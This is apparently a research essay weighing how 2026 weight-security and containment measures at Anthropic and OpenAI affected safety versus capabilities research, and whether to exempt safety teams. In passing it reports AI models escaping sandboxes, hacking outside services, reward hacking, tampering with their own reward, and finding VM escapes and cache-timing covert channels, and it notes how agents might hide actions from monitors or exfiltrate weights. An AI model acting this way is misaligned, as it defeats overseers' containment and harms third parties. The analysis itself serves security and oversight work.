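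Training methods may transfer more easily than internal directions. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that AI agents had developed methods for making a model less deceptive, and that the best method also worked on a model 4.5 times larger. Two increases of that size would make a model about 20 times larger, but a method that works after the first increase may fail after the second.

### Which questions a stand-in can answer

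How useful a stand-in is depends on whether the research question is about models in general or one particular model. Capabilities researchers face similar questions.

| Safety question | Is a stand-in enough? | Similar capabilities question |
|---|---|---|
| Does a new method work? | Mostly, with a final test on the restricted model | Does a new architecture learn faster? |
| Is a mechanism common to many models? | Yes, if several different models have it | Does error fall steadily as models grow? |
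| Is this model safe to release? | No | Does this model reach its target scores? |
| Why did this model misbehave? | Only to suggest explanations | Why did this training run fail? |

Much method development already uses weaker models as stand-ins. *AIs at the current capability level may be important for future safety* says that lots of safety research runs on these models because they are cheaper and more convenient. Restrictions on the newest weights don't slow that work. But researchers' use of weaker models doesn't prove that the results carry over to stronger ones.

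Researchers looking for a general mechanism will learn more from several varied models than from one new model. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, looked for attention heads that focus on the previous token in small models with 14 to 410 million weights. These heads developed very consistently during training, but their positions in the network varied more. Researchers could therefore expect to find the same kind of head in a restricted model, but they would have to search for it again. Trott writes that the field lacks clear principles for predicting which findings will generalise.

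A stand-in can't replace the restricted model in a release decision. An open model could have helped Anthropic develop the lens it used in the blackmail test, but it couldn't have shown that Claude Sonnet 4.5's perfect score depended partly on recognising the test. Similarly, if a model falsifies a score, researchers can try to reproduce the behaviour in a stand-in and see what causes it there, but they need the original model to find out whether the cause was the same.

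### Extrapolation in capabilities research

Capabilities researchers also study small models and hope that the results hold for large ones. They have a better way to predict this. The usual formula for a model's error in predicting text, called a scaling law, is

*L* = *E* + *A* · *C*^(−α)

where *C* is the computing power used in training, *E* is the error that no amount of computing power removes, and *A* and α are constants that researchers estimate from small runs. Suppose that each tenfold increase in *C* cuts the removable error by 20 percent, which means an α of about 0.1. Runs with 1, 10 and 100 units of computing power would leave 100, 80 and 64 percent of it. The researchers would predict 41 percent at 10,000 units, and the large run would tell them whether they were right.

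*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) lists tests of scaling laws on text, images, video and mathematics. Safety researchers have no formula with a comparable record for predicting how deception, or a model's ability to recognize tests, changes with size. Capabilities researchers' advantage is limited, though, because scaling laws predict average error rather than particular skills. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) states that a practical theory of which new abilities will emerge "remains elusive".

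Safety researchers have more reason than capabilities researchers to repeat their tests on the restricted model, even if their findings transfer just as often, because their errors can be harder to notice. When a capabilities researcher extrapolates badly from a smaller model, the large model usually learns more slowly than predicted, and the team sees this on a graph. But if a safety researcher wrongly assumes that a monitor will work on a larger model, it may miss bad behaviour without anyone noticing.

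Using smaller or open-weight models as stand-ins helps both safety and capabilities research, but restrictions can still slow safety research more if more of its work needs checking on the newest model. As a hypothetical example, suppose a safety project and a capabilities project would each take 12 months without restrictions, and restrictions triple the time for any work on the newest model. Without stand-ins, both projects would take 36 months. If the safety team can do 8 months of its work on a stand-in and the capabilities team can do 10, the safety project takes 8 + 3 × 4 = 20 months and the capabilities project takes 10 + 3 × 2 = 16. If the safety team could also do 10 months on a stand-in, both projects would take 16 months.

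### What outside researchers have done with open models

Researchers outside the laboratories have mostly lacked access to the weights of closed models, so their work gives some idea of what can be done with smaller and open-weight models. University researchers produced both comparisons of models' internals described above, and Usama and Chang needed only about 30 hours of GPU time. Casper and colleagues write that the release of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model, made it possible to do independent safety research on a model close to the frontier.

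Researchers have also used open models to test whether removing dangerous material from training data gives a model safeguards that are hard to undo later. Casper and colleagues report that such filtering significantly reduced models' knowledge of topics related to biological risks in some studies, but was ineffective in another study for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. They suspect that the details of the filtering matter, so a laboratory would have to test its own filter on its own models.

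Outside researchers complain most about questions that depend on a particular closed model. *Model access for third-parties* says that in late June 2026 the most powerful internal models were unavailable to the public at any price. Its author had not heard safety researchers complain that a model's refusals blocked their work, but several people replied with examples. One wrote that safeguards against cyberattacks had been "a huge issue" for their control research, including on Claude Opus 4.8. Another commenter thought that studying a model depends much more on fine-tuning and access to its internals than using it as an assistant does, and a better chatbot subscription wouldn't provide that access.

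Outsiders also have less computing power, which makes open models look like worse substitutes than they would be inside a laboratory. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla suggests running it on at least 64 AI chips. Tom's Hardware reports that the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top score on Mozilla's chart, and the best that fits on one GPU scored 23 points below. A frontier laboratory could easily run the largest open models. Its safety team would also know how the restricted model was built, which would help it choose a stand-in, and could ask a colleague with access to run the final test.

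## Evidence on who has borne the cost so far

No laboratory appears to have published a measurement of how much its restrictions slowed safety research compared with capabilities research. To make one, a laboratory would record how long projects in each field took before and after it tightened access, and calculate

*D* = (safety time after / safety time before) ÷ (capabilities time after / capabilities time before)

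A value of *D* above 1 would mean that safety projects had slowed down more than capabilities projects. Comparing the fields matters because other things change at the same time. Suppose AI agents speed up all research while the restrictions slow it, so that a typical safety project goes from 10 weeks to 12 and a typical capabilities project from 10 weeks to 9 (invented numbers). *D* is then 1.2/0.9, or about 1.33. If agents help both fields equally, the restrictions have lengthened safety projects by about a third relative to capabilities projects.

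Without such figures, the best evidence is what Anthropic and OpenAI have written about the work they stopped, moved or delayed in 2026. Much of the press coverage repeats their statements, so it adds little independent support. Both companies also have a reason to emphasise what they gave up for safety.

| Date in 2026 | Measure | Purpose | Work that visibly stopped or slowed |
|---|---|---|---|
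| April | Anthropic cuts standing access to systems that hold weights | Weight protection | None reported |
| April | Anthropic blocks outbound traffic from its computing clusters by default | Weight protection and containment | None reported |
| April to early summer | Anthropic moves staff to security work | Weight protection and containment | Product development, pretraining, reinforcement learning |
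| April | Anthropic freezes changes to its training environments | Preventing reward hacking | Reinforcement learning |
| July and August | Anthropic pauses cyber evaluations and riskier training environments | Containment | Safety testing, reinforcement learning |
| July and August | OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning on its latest models | Containment | Reinforcement learning |
| August | OpenAI moves Astra work to stricter environments | Mostly containment | Training and evaluation |
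| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI pauses work on its most capable models | Containment | Training, evaluation, tool use |

Anthropic's cut in standing access is the measure most relevant to Braun's prediction, but nobody has reported an effect on research from it or from one other measure.

### What Anthropic moved and stopped

The cut was part of a larger effort. In early April, Anthropic's security team began directing work across the company towards stronger defences, "superseding other work (including research) where necessary". The company had decided that its Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. Its employees were also using autonomous agents on a scale its older access controls weren't built for.

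About 150 product engineers at Anthropic moved to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers left pretraining or reinforcement learning to work on safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. If the 150 engineers spent two months each, product development lost 25 engineer-years. Anthropic mentions no similar loss for its interpretability or alignment teams, and its safeguards work gained people. The losses it describes therefore fell on product and capabilities work.

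But moving staff to build defences is a burden that ends when the defences are finished. Braun's prediction is about the continuing burden of working behind them, so the loss of standing access (permission that is always on) matters more to it. People who lose standing access may still be able to get in, but they have to ask each time.

Interpretability researchers probably need access to model weights more often than engineers who start long training runs, so requesting temporary permission could take more of their time even if Anthropic applied the same rules to everyone. The company doesn't say how many accounts lost standing access, which teams they belonged to, or how long approval takes.

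The company's researchers kept some deep access. In August, they were using interpretability methods to inspect the internal states of models that had misbehaved that summer. They had also trained a flaw into a large Opus-class model to find out whether cheating in training leads to worse behaviour elsewhere. They used 80 real training environments in which models had cheated or could have cheated. In simulations, the resulting model attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. Both kinds of research were therefore still possible at least three months after the April effort began, though they may have taken longer than they would have in March.

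In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production reinforcement learning environments for about a month, so a comparison of its projects before and after April would also have to allow for the freeze. (An environment is a task with its tools and scoring.) New environments were arriving faster than the company's systems could check them. Some training runs had also accidentally rewarded or penalised the model's written reasoning, which could teach a model to hide what it is doing.

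During the freeze, staff flagged more than 10 percent of the environments for reward hacking, broken tasks or configuration errors, and reinstated them only after fixing them. This delayed reinforcement learning for reasons unrelated to theft. Attributing the whole delay to weight security would overestimate how much security slowed capabilities research, and so underestimate *D*.

### Why containment interrupts safety tests

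Safety tests that deliberately provoke the behaviour containment is meant to prevent are unusually likely to go wrong. An evaluator measuring how well a model can hack has to switch off the safeguards that would make it refuse. Anthropic writes that such tests also favour persistence and creativity in getting around obstacles, and that evaluators run them many thousands of times.

On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cyber evaluations. The models were running without their usual safeguards, and a third party's test environment had access to the internet by mistake. Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations of its unreleased models and briefly paused its internal ones. It also paused higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. The company told Axios that the pauses in training gave it time to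 deploy real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes, the isolated environments in which models run (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*).

By 31 August, the cyber evaluations and most reinforcement learning had resumed. Some high-risk training environments still needed human review or a better monitor.

During the pause, external cyber evaluation of unreleased models lost all its output, while reinforcement learning lost only its riskier environments, so this kind of safety research lost a larger share of its output. The loss was unrelated to reading weights, and the pause would not necessarily have affected a team studying activations.

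Researchers can make some dangerous tests safer by simulating the model's tools. When Anthropic tested the model it had trained to cheat, another language model simulated every tool, so the attacks never reached a real system. This works well for finding out what a model would try to do, but less well for finding out whether an attack would succeed, because the simulated system may not respond as a real one would.

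### OpenAI's pauses in July and August

OpenAI began restricting its research in July, after its models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services (Forlini, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026). On 20 July, OpenAI shut down the service that ran code during training, and later restored it with more restrictions. It also stopped running its strongest models in research clusters if they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. Staff then reviewed each workload before letting it resume.

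These rules applied to what the model could do, whatever the purpose of the experiment, so they would have stopped a safety test of an agent as readily as a training run. An interpretability researcher who records activations from a fixed set of texts needs no tools, so a restriction on tools alone wouldn't have stopped that work.

The largest identifiable losses were in capabilities research. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run did not restart until 28 August, more than five weeks after the first shutdown, and the company was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the pause and extra safety work had also delayed Astra's release by "a certain number of weeks". OpenAI stressed that it had not paused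 all research, training or products. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had also shifted resources towards safety.

Safety researchers also had delays. In mid-August, some training and evaluations of Astra met the new security requirements, but many workloads had not yet moved to stricter environments. OpenAI was moving safety and alignment workloads first, which probably shortened their delays, but it didn't publish waiting times for safety or capabilities research.

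Its new monitoring also creates continuing work for safety staff. The most serious alerts go to the safety, security and research teams together. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are supposed to pause the activity.

Weight protection was part of the August measures. The Hacker News' *OpenAI's Next AI Model Astra Shows Cyber Performance* (2026) lists "enhanced model weight protections and encryption" among the controls for more capable models. The other controls mostly concern isolation, monitoring, and access to networks and tools. When OpenAI reported great cost and delays later that month, it described those other controls at length but gave no separate figure for weight protection.

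### What OpenAI's computing figures can show

OpenAI's most detailed figures cover the week after 7 August. That day, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the company's highest level of cyber risk. OpenAI reports that after Astra work moved to stricter environments, computing power for Astra-class reinforcement learning fell by a further 59.2 percent and computing power for other models rose by 17.2 percent. These changes produced the 85 percent offset mentioned earlier.

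These three numbers are enough to estimate how much of the work used Astra. If Astra-class work had *A* GPUs before the change and other models had *B*, then

0.172*B* = 0.85 × 0.592*A*

so *B* was about 2.9 times *A*. Astra's share of the computing power therefore fell from about 25 to 11 percent, and the total fell by only about 2 percent.

The drop in Astra work may overstate the loss to capabilities research because it is measured from an unusual period. Between 20 July and 6 August, most of the computing power for Astra-class reinforcement learning went to runs meant to test safety and security improvements. Some of the later drop may have occurred because those tests had finished. The figures also leave out interpretability and don't separate safety projects from capabilities projects.

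OpenAI also measured the number of experiments per active experimenter, which in August was the highest since the company began tracking it in January 2025. But researchers were using more AI agents and had more computing power than before, so the number might have been even higher without the restrictions.

The average per active experimenter also leaves out researchers who couldn't run any experiments. Suppose 100 researchers run 10 experiments each, and a restriction stops 10 of them from running any. If the other 90 each run 11, the average rises by 10 percent, while the total falls from 1,000 to 990. The average would rise even if the 10 blocked researchers were an entire interpretability team.

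### The eleven-day pause in September

In September, OpenAI's containment measures stopped both safety tests and training. On 20 September, a model in training got out of its offline environment through a misconfiguration in DNS, the internet's address system. OpenAI then announced a pause in all other training, evaluation and tool-using inference for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The pause ended on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

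It is less clear whether interpretability research stopped. The announcement's wording would have allowed researchers to keep recording activations from fixed texts. But recording new activations requires running the model, and OpenAI later said that it had resumed "internal inference" of its frontier models on 1 October, which suggests that it had stopped running them for most purposes. Researchers could still have analysed saved activations or worked on a weaker model.

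Like a wait for approval, this pause could have slowed a brief safety test by a larger factor than a long training run, because the same delay adds proportionally more time to a short project. Safety research wouldn't necessarily have fallen behind, because the models it had to test were delayed too.

OpenAI made at least one exception during the pause. While other evaluations were stopped, it had teams of agents, powered by the models best at hacking, look for weaknesses in its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and ways to escape from virtual machines, which are simulated computers that isolate a program from the real one. They also found a way to pass messages between isolated agents by changing what was in a processor's cache and timing how long data took to load, according to ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026). OpenAI has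 since reserved substantial computing power for continuous tests of this kind.

Training resumed without live internet access, using saved copies of web pages and simulated applications instead. OpenAI says that training and most testing do not need the real internet, which implies that some tests do. Anthropic wants cyber evaluations to run offline by default but accepts that some need a connection. It plans to work with outside evaluators to check whether they can reliably stop a model that goes beyond its task. Until they can, the restriction may do more lasting harm to the safety tests that need a connection than to training, which can continue offline.

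By November, OpenAI's new safety requirements were also slowing its releases, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The company writes that it now prepares safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough for its next stage. It also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, 2026). That delay resulted from the model's behaviour, so it shouldn't count as an effect of restricting researchers' access.

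### Accounts from staff and outside reviewers

Employees could fill some of the gaps in the companies' accounts, but first-hand reports from interpretability or alignment researchers about waiting for access to weights are hard to find. The lack of reports is only weak evidence that nothing is wrong, because an employee who described an access system in detail might help an attacker and would probably break a confidentiality agreement.

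The closest thing to testimony about how security measures slow work is a series of anonymous posts on X in September by a security engineer at OpenAI. The engineer wrote that thousands of researchers build, change and test training environments, which need many different resources and tools. Almost every post drew five to ten replies telling OpenAI simply to disconnect its models from the internet, and the engineer took this as a sign that the public understood little about the work. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026), a Greek news report, summarises the posts and reports that OpenAI had earlier confirmed the engineer's position. The posts help explain why isolation is slow to build, but the burden they describe falls mainly on the people who make training environments, most of whom probably work on capabilities.

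InfoCom also reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, thought separating AI data centres from the internet would in practice require moving research teams into them, in Iowa or elsewhere. He doubted that the safety benefits would justify this for a company that did it alone. His description resembles the draft SL5 standard, under which staff can reach the protected network only from hardened rooms. OpenAI's measures restrict what models can reach, and nothing in its accounts suggests that researchers had to move. Adler was predicting the burden of a stricter system that he had not worked under.

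Some former safety researchers have complained about outsiders' access. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent groups to assess its models from within the company. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the newsletter author thezvi quotes three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed. They think the terms make it easy for the company to hide things. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalls watching outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in their access to safety-relevant information.

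According to thezvi, OpenAI's stated reason for the dismissals was improper sharing of information during outside work on safety, and the dismissals may discourage others from collaborating. That would harm safety research. Braun's list includes a similar harm, the loss of colleagues to consult, but this one comes from secrecy about the company's work, and better tools for studying protected weights wouldn't remove it.

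The same agreements suggest that OpenAI still considers deep access to new models practical. Goodfire's interpretability researchers are to analyse the models' internals and help monitor and debug training runs. METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, is to sample from checkpoints of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. These are plans, and they don't show how long an ordinary employee waits for similar access.

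METR and Redwood Research reviewed part of OpenAI's internal security in a pilot earlier in 2026. They found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told them that it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its product safeguards, but they had not verified this. Their review shows that outsiders can test a laboratory's claims about its security, but nobody has tested its claims about delays to research.

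### The UK AI Security Institute's lost access

Outside safety testers also lost access to some new models in September 2026. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first letting UK AISI test it, though it had given similar US bodies access. The institute had never missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna with the institute until US authorities had tested them. Neither company had replied to questions about this when ITPro published *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

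Safety testing clearly suffered here, but the reported reason was the order in which governments should see new models. The institute's director wrote that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1 when it came out. OpenAI had let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before release, even though it had introduced its strictest security for that model. If weight theft had been the main concern, one would expect OpenAI to have withheld Astra before other models.

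The institute couldn't even prompt the models, so a remote interface that hid the weights perfectly wouldn't have solved the problem. After Opus 5.5 went on sale, the institute could presumably test the public version, but by then the results couldn't affect the decision to release it.

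## Exemptions for safety teams and their effect on security

A laboratory that restricts access to its weights could try to avoid holding up safety research by exempting its safety teams, giving them wider, earlier or faster access than other staff. Even a laboratory with a good remote interface might need an exemption for experiments that the interface can't run. But anyone who takes over a safety researcher's account also gets that researcher's access.

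### Forms of exemption

| Exemption | Time it saves | New route to the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Looser rules | Much of the wait for approval | Unchecked code, or larger exports of data |
| First place in the queue | The wait behind other teams, but not the review itself | None, unless reviewers rush |
| Deep access for a few named people | Separate approval for each of their experiments | A few accounts that are well worth attacking |
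| A set-aside copy of the model inside the enclave | The wait for computing power | Another copy, on more machines |
| Security engineers assigned to safety projects | Rejected requests and rewritten code | Code approved by someone who helped write it |

Looser rules can save the most time. They would save the researcher 30 hours in the earlier example of an interpretability session with 30 approvals. The risk depends on which rule the laboratory loosens. Suppose malicious software hidden in the researcher's tools tries to steal a 500-gigabyte version of the model. If the laboratory has stopped reviewing the researcher's code but kept the egress limit from RAND's example, the theft would still take more than 140 years. If it has also raised the limit to 10 gigabytes a day to let the researcher export activations, the theft would take 50 days.

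Running unreviewed code behind a tight egress limit would be normal practice at RAND's SL3 but an exemption under the draft SL5 standard.

Security teams generally try to remove exemptions. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among the company's next steps. Anthropic didn't say which teams had these exceptions or why.

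Giving deep access to a few named people limits the number of accounts to watch. Under the system Anthropic described in 2025, any employee who needs the weights has to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The permission then expires automatically. A laboratory with a system like this could let five safety researchers keep their permission for a whole day, so they could work without interruption. But if 50 researchers depended on those five to run their experiments, the 50 might wait for a colleague instead of a security reviewer. The five would also be obvious targets for bribery or blackmail.

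A copy of the weights set aside for safety researchers helps most when they are waiting for GPUs, as staff running evaluations did at Shanghai AI Laboratory. With a copy on separate machines, researchers could start work immediately, and a failed experiment wouldn't interrupt a training run. The copy would be behind the same egress limit as the original, but the laboratory would have more machines to defend and another copy to track.

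Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) allowed the company to store model weights on a single-purpose isolated network as a stopgap if its normal systems weren't yet secure enough. Research is harder on such a network. In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototype environments with extreme security and was running workloads in them to find out how much productivity it would lose. It has not published figures from these tests, though such figures could show which kinds of research most need an exemption.

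Security engineers who join a safety project can build tools that need approval only once and help design experiments that pass review the first time. But security staff are scarce. In May 2025, 5.2 percent of Anthropic's employees worked in security or related roles. At that rate, a company of 1,000 people would have 52, and assigning five of them to safety projects would use about a tenth of its security staff. Someone outside the project should still approve the code, because an engineer who helped write it is less likely to notice its flaws.

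### OpenAI's priority for safety workloads

In the clearest real case, OpenAI gave safety and alignment workloads priority in August 2026 when it moved to stricter environments for Astra. Those workloads still had to meet the same requirements as everything else, including stronger isolation for code written by models.

A hypothetical example shows how much priority can help. Suppose a company has to move 100 workloads, 20 of them for safety research, and can move five a day. In random order, workloads of both kinds resume after 10.5 days on average. If the safety workloads go first, they resume after an average of 2.5 days, which is eight days sooner, and the others resume after an average of 12.5 days, which is two days later.

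Giving safety teams priority during the move doesn't create a new way to access the weights. Someone must decide what counts as safety, though, and OpenAI didn't publish its criteria. The benefit ends when the last workload has moved, unless safety teams keep their priority for code reviews and computing power. Priority can't help with restrictions that remain after the move, such as a ban on exporting activations.

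OpenAI came closer to a looser rule during its September pause, when it kept some agents running to test its own security. That exception doesn't show that interpretability or alignment teams got similar treatment.

### How extra accounts change the risk

Suppose that each account with direct weight access has a 0.2 percent chance of being compromised in a year, and that the accounts are independent of one another. (These numbers are invented.) The chance that an attacker compromises at least one of *n* accounts is

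1 − 0.998ⁿ

which is 9.5 percent for 50 accounts and 13.1 percent for 70. Giving 20 safety researchers direct access would therefore add 3.6 percentage points.

Some accounts are easier to compromise than others, and attackers look for the weakest ones. If the laboratory relaxed its checks on the 20 new accounts and each had a 1 percent chance of being compromised, the total chance of a compromise would be 26 percent. If it guarded them unusually well and the chance was 0.05 percent each, the total would be 10.4 percent.

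The accounts also aren't independent. A flaw in the login system could expose all 70 at once, in which case the 20 extra accounts would make little difference. An attacker who compromises an account must also still get the weights out. If monitoring stopped three quarters of attackers before they did so, the yearly chance of theft with 70 accounts would be 3.4 percent, compared with 9.5 percent for 50 accounts without monitoring.

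A two-person rule changes the result even more. Suppose an attacker needs to compromise two accounts in the same year, one to request access and one to approve it.

| Arrangement | Yearly chance that an attacker gets access |
|---|---|
| 50 accounts, any one is enough | 9.5% |
| 70 accounts, any one is enough | 13.1% |
| 50 accounts, the attacker needs two | 0.5% |
| 70 accounts, the attacker needs two | 0.9% |
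| 50 accounts under the two-person rule and 20 exempt from it | 4.4% |

The 20 safety researchers add 0.4 percentage points to the risk if they follow the two-person rule and 3.9 if they are exempt from it. The safest exemption in this example gives more people access but keeps the second approver. The table understates the risk under the two-person rule, because an attacker might need only one account if an honest colleague approves a plausible request.

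### Which insiders Anthropic's standard covers

Exempt safety researchers would be insiders with access to the weights, and a security standard that protects against theft by other employees may not protect against theft by them. Anthropic's ASL-3 Security Standard (AI Safety Level 3, on Anthropic's own scale, not RAND's) is meant to protect weights from most attackers, including criminal groups and some employees. Until May 2025, the only insiders it excluded from those attackers were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", according to the changelog in Anthropic's policy. Anthropic then widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones.

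Anthropic defined a "sophisticated" insider by access rather than skill, as anyone who has continuing access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. A basic insider has no such access and cannot request it. An expert hacker in the finance department could therefore be a basic insider, while a new interpretability researcher who can request an hour's access would be a sophisticated one.

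Anthropic called this a minor revision and gave a reason for each of the two dangers the standard was meant to address. For chemical and biological weapons, it was concerned about large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which it thought more likely through a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around the safeguards) than through theft. It added that few employees could steal the model. For models able to do the work of a junior AI researcher, it was mainly concerned that they might sabotage the company from inside, which requires no theft.

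The first reason is fairly convincing for a model whose main danger is helping amateurs. It weakens as models become more valuable, because a thief who wants the model for some other purpose could still spread it widely. The second reason leaves out what a competitor could do with a stolen model that speeds up AI research. The number of people excluded also matters, but Anthropic didn't publish it.

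The change applied to everyone with access, so it wasn't an exemption for safety teams. These employees' accounts also kept some protection, because the standard still covered criminal groups, which often get into a company by taking over an honest employee's account. The two-person approval system that Anthropic described in the same month makes it harder to get in this way.

Anthropic's rewritten policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), recommends that once AI can automate the work of large research teams, laboratories should make sure that even malicious employees with the highest level of access, including the chief executive, can't do much to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic presents this as an industry-wide recommendation and says it can't commit to following it alone. A laboratory that met it would have to restrict or monitor exempt safety researchers as carefully as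 anyone else.

### Objections to exempting safety teams

Security staff can object that an attacker needs to compromise only one exempt group. If 450 employees work under strict rules and 50 work under loose ones, the strict rules do little to stop a thief who can get in through the 50. This is a good objection to looser rules, and the 4.4 percent in the table is an example of it. It hardly applies to priority in the queue or help from security engineers, because every experiment still goes through the same checks. It partly applies to a set-aside copy, which gives attackers another target but can be kept behind the same defences.

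Teams would also relabel their work as safety research to qualify for an exemption. They could do so honestly, since work on reward hacking can count as either safety or capabilities research. In the hypothetical laboratory described earlier, giving direct access to the 100 people who do such work, as well as to the 50 safety researchers, would raise the chance of at least one compromised account from 9.5 to 25.9 percent. Relabelling would make priority in a queue less useful too, because priority saves little time if most people in the queue have it.

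The laboratory could avoid much of this by basing exemptions on what an experiment does. For example, it could approve projects faster if they record activations from a fixed set of texts and export only averages. Capabilities teams could use this rule too, but would gain only the access it allows. If the laboratory wanted to favour safety research further, a committee could give a fixed number of priority places to particular projects and later check how the teams used them.

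Anthropic already uses a similar approach for customers. Vetted organisations can get exemptions from some of the filters that block dangerous biological information, but Anthropic continues to monitor them and can switch the filters back on. Although these exemptions don't involve access to the weights, they show how a company can tie an exemption to a specific need and withdraw it if someone misuses it.

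An exemption for a safety team could also easily extend to the AI agents that work for it. Safety research would be especially useful work for an agent trying to copy out its own weights or weaken its monitor. Anthropic's policy counts AI systems as possible insiders. By January 2027, the company aims to keep central records of all critical AI development and have AI search them for suspicious behaviour by people and models.

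The account formula fails badly for agents because it assumes that each one misbehaves independently. For 1,000 agents that each had a 0.2 percent chance of misbehaving, it would give an 86 percent chance that at least one did. But 1,000 copies of the same model are likely to share the same flaws. It may be quite likely that none of them misbehaves, but also that many will if one does. Copies of that model would then be poor choices to approve one another's requests.

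A laboratory can exempt a person without exempting that person's agents. The agents could write the code for an experiment, and the person could submit it for review. If this is too slow, a weaker model that the laboratory has more reason to trust could run the experiment. Both options lose some of the speed that agents provide, especially for a safety team that relies heavily on them.

### Access for outside evaluators

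Outside evaluators need a special exemption because they don't work for the laboratory. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) says that these evaluators often get limited access, information and time, which can make their evaluations less rigorous.

In *Labs should give deeper model access to independent safety researchers*, Zach Stein-Perlman lists several kinds of access that laboratories could offer:

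- a version of the model trained to be helpful but not to refuse harmful requests
- permission to fine-tune the model
- access to its activations and the scores it gives to possible next words
- more speculatively, a service in which researchers send code, the laboratory runs it on the model, and the researchers get back the results

None of these requires handing over the weights. Stein-Perlman thinks laboratories should restrict the kinds of access that could effectively leak them, but could give a moderate number of researchers limited access and still keep control of the model. His list is for researchers who want to improve their own work, but evaluators who assess a company's risks also need to know how it trains and monitors its models.

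Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version of a model is too late, because some of the worst risks may arise while the company is using the model internally. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. The next month, Anthropic gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly like those of its own risk assessment teams, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval, but Anthropic may ask it to remove a few kinds of information, including details of a model's architecture. Those details would also help a thief run stolen weights.

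thezvi welcomes OpenAI's November agreements with four outside groups but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

Employee-level access needn't include direct access to the weights, which most employees don't need either. If all six METR researchers had direct access, the chance of at least one compromised account in the invented example would rise from 9.5 to 10.6 percent. Evaluators can do much of their work with documents, transcripts and interviews. Someone who stole this material would learn company secrets but couldn't use it to run the model.

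### When theft would cost more than delay

Braun and Brundage seem to disagree about how much delay a laboratory should accept. Braun calls slower research a "minimal price" for a company whose technology might cause extreme harm. Brundage thinks a security measure would be untenable if it slowed a company's research or products by 50 percent, because no company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor when he wrote. He thinks the same of a measure that annoyed researchers so much that they all left for a competitor.

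Braun, though, is writing about what a responsible company should accept, while Brundage is writing about what a company can sustain if its competitors don't do the same. Brundage also thinks that most security measures impose a burden much smaller than 50 percent, and that weights are easier to protect than other secrets because the files are so large and few people need access to them.

He wants companies and governments to share the cost. One of his priorities is confidential computing, in which chips protect data even from whoever controls the rest of the machine. The features available when he wrote didn't work for the largest models and hadn't been tested enough. He also wants open-source designs for interfaces that laboratories could adapt for their own staff. If one laboratory spent two years building such an interface and published the design, others might be able to add it much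 faster.

But the interfaces he describes would let employees sample from models and fine-tune them, and he doesn't mention access to activations. Like Tinker, these interfaces would leave most interpretability researchers needing exemptions, unless someone also paid for an interface to the model's internals.

Whether an exemption is worthwhile depends on how much time it saves, how much it raises the chance of theft, and what a theft would cost. Suppose that looser rules for a safety team save two months of delay a year and raise the yearly chance of theft by 3.5 percentage points, roughly what exempting 20 people from the two-person rule did in the example. If the cost of theft is also measured in months of lost safety research, the exemption is worthwhile as long as a theft would cost less than

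2 / 0.035 ≈ 57 months

This calculation overstates the benefit of looser rules because it compares them with doing nothing. If priority in the queue and help from security engineers would save a month and a half without looser rules, then loosening the rules saves only another half a month. A theft would then have to cause a loss of only about 14 months for looser rules to do more harm than good.

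A theft might well do less harm than that if the thief would soon have had an equally good model anyway. Suppose a competitor is four months behind, and each month it gains takes a month of preparation away from safety researchers. A 3.5 percent chance of losing four months is an expected loss of about four days. On this measure, saving even half a month of research outweighs the risk. The same reasoning applies to a model that open-weight models will soon match.

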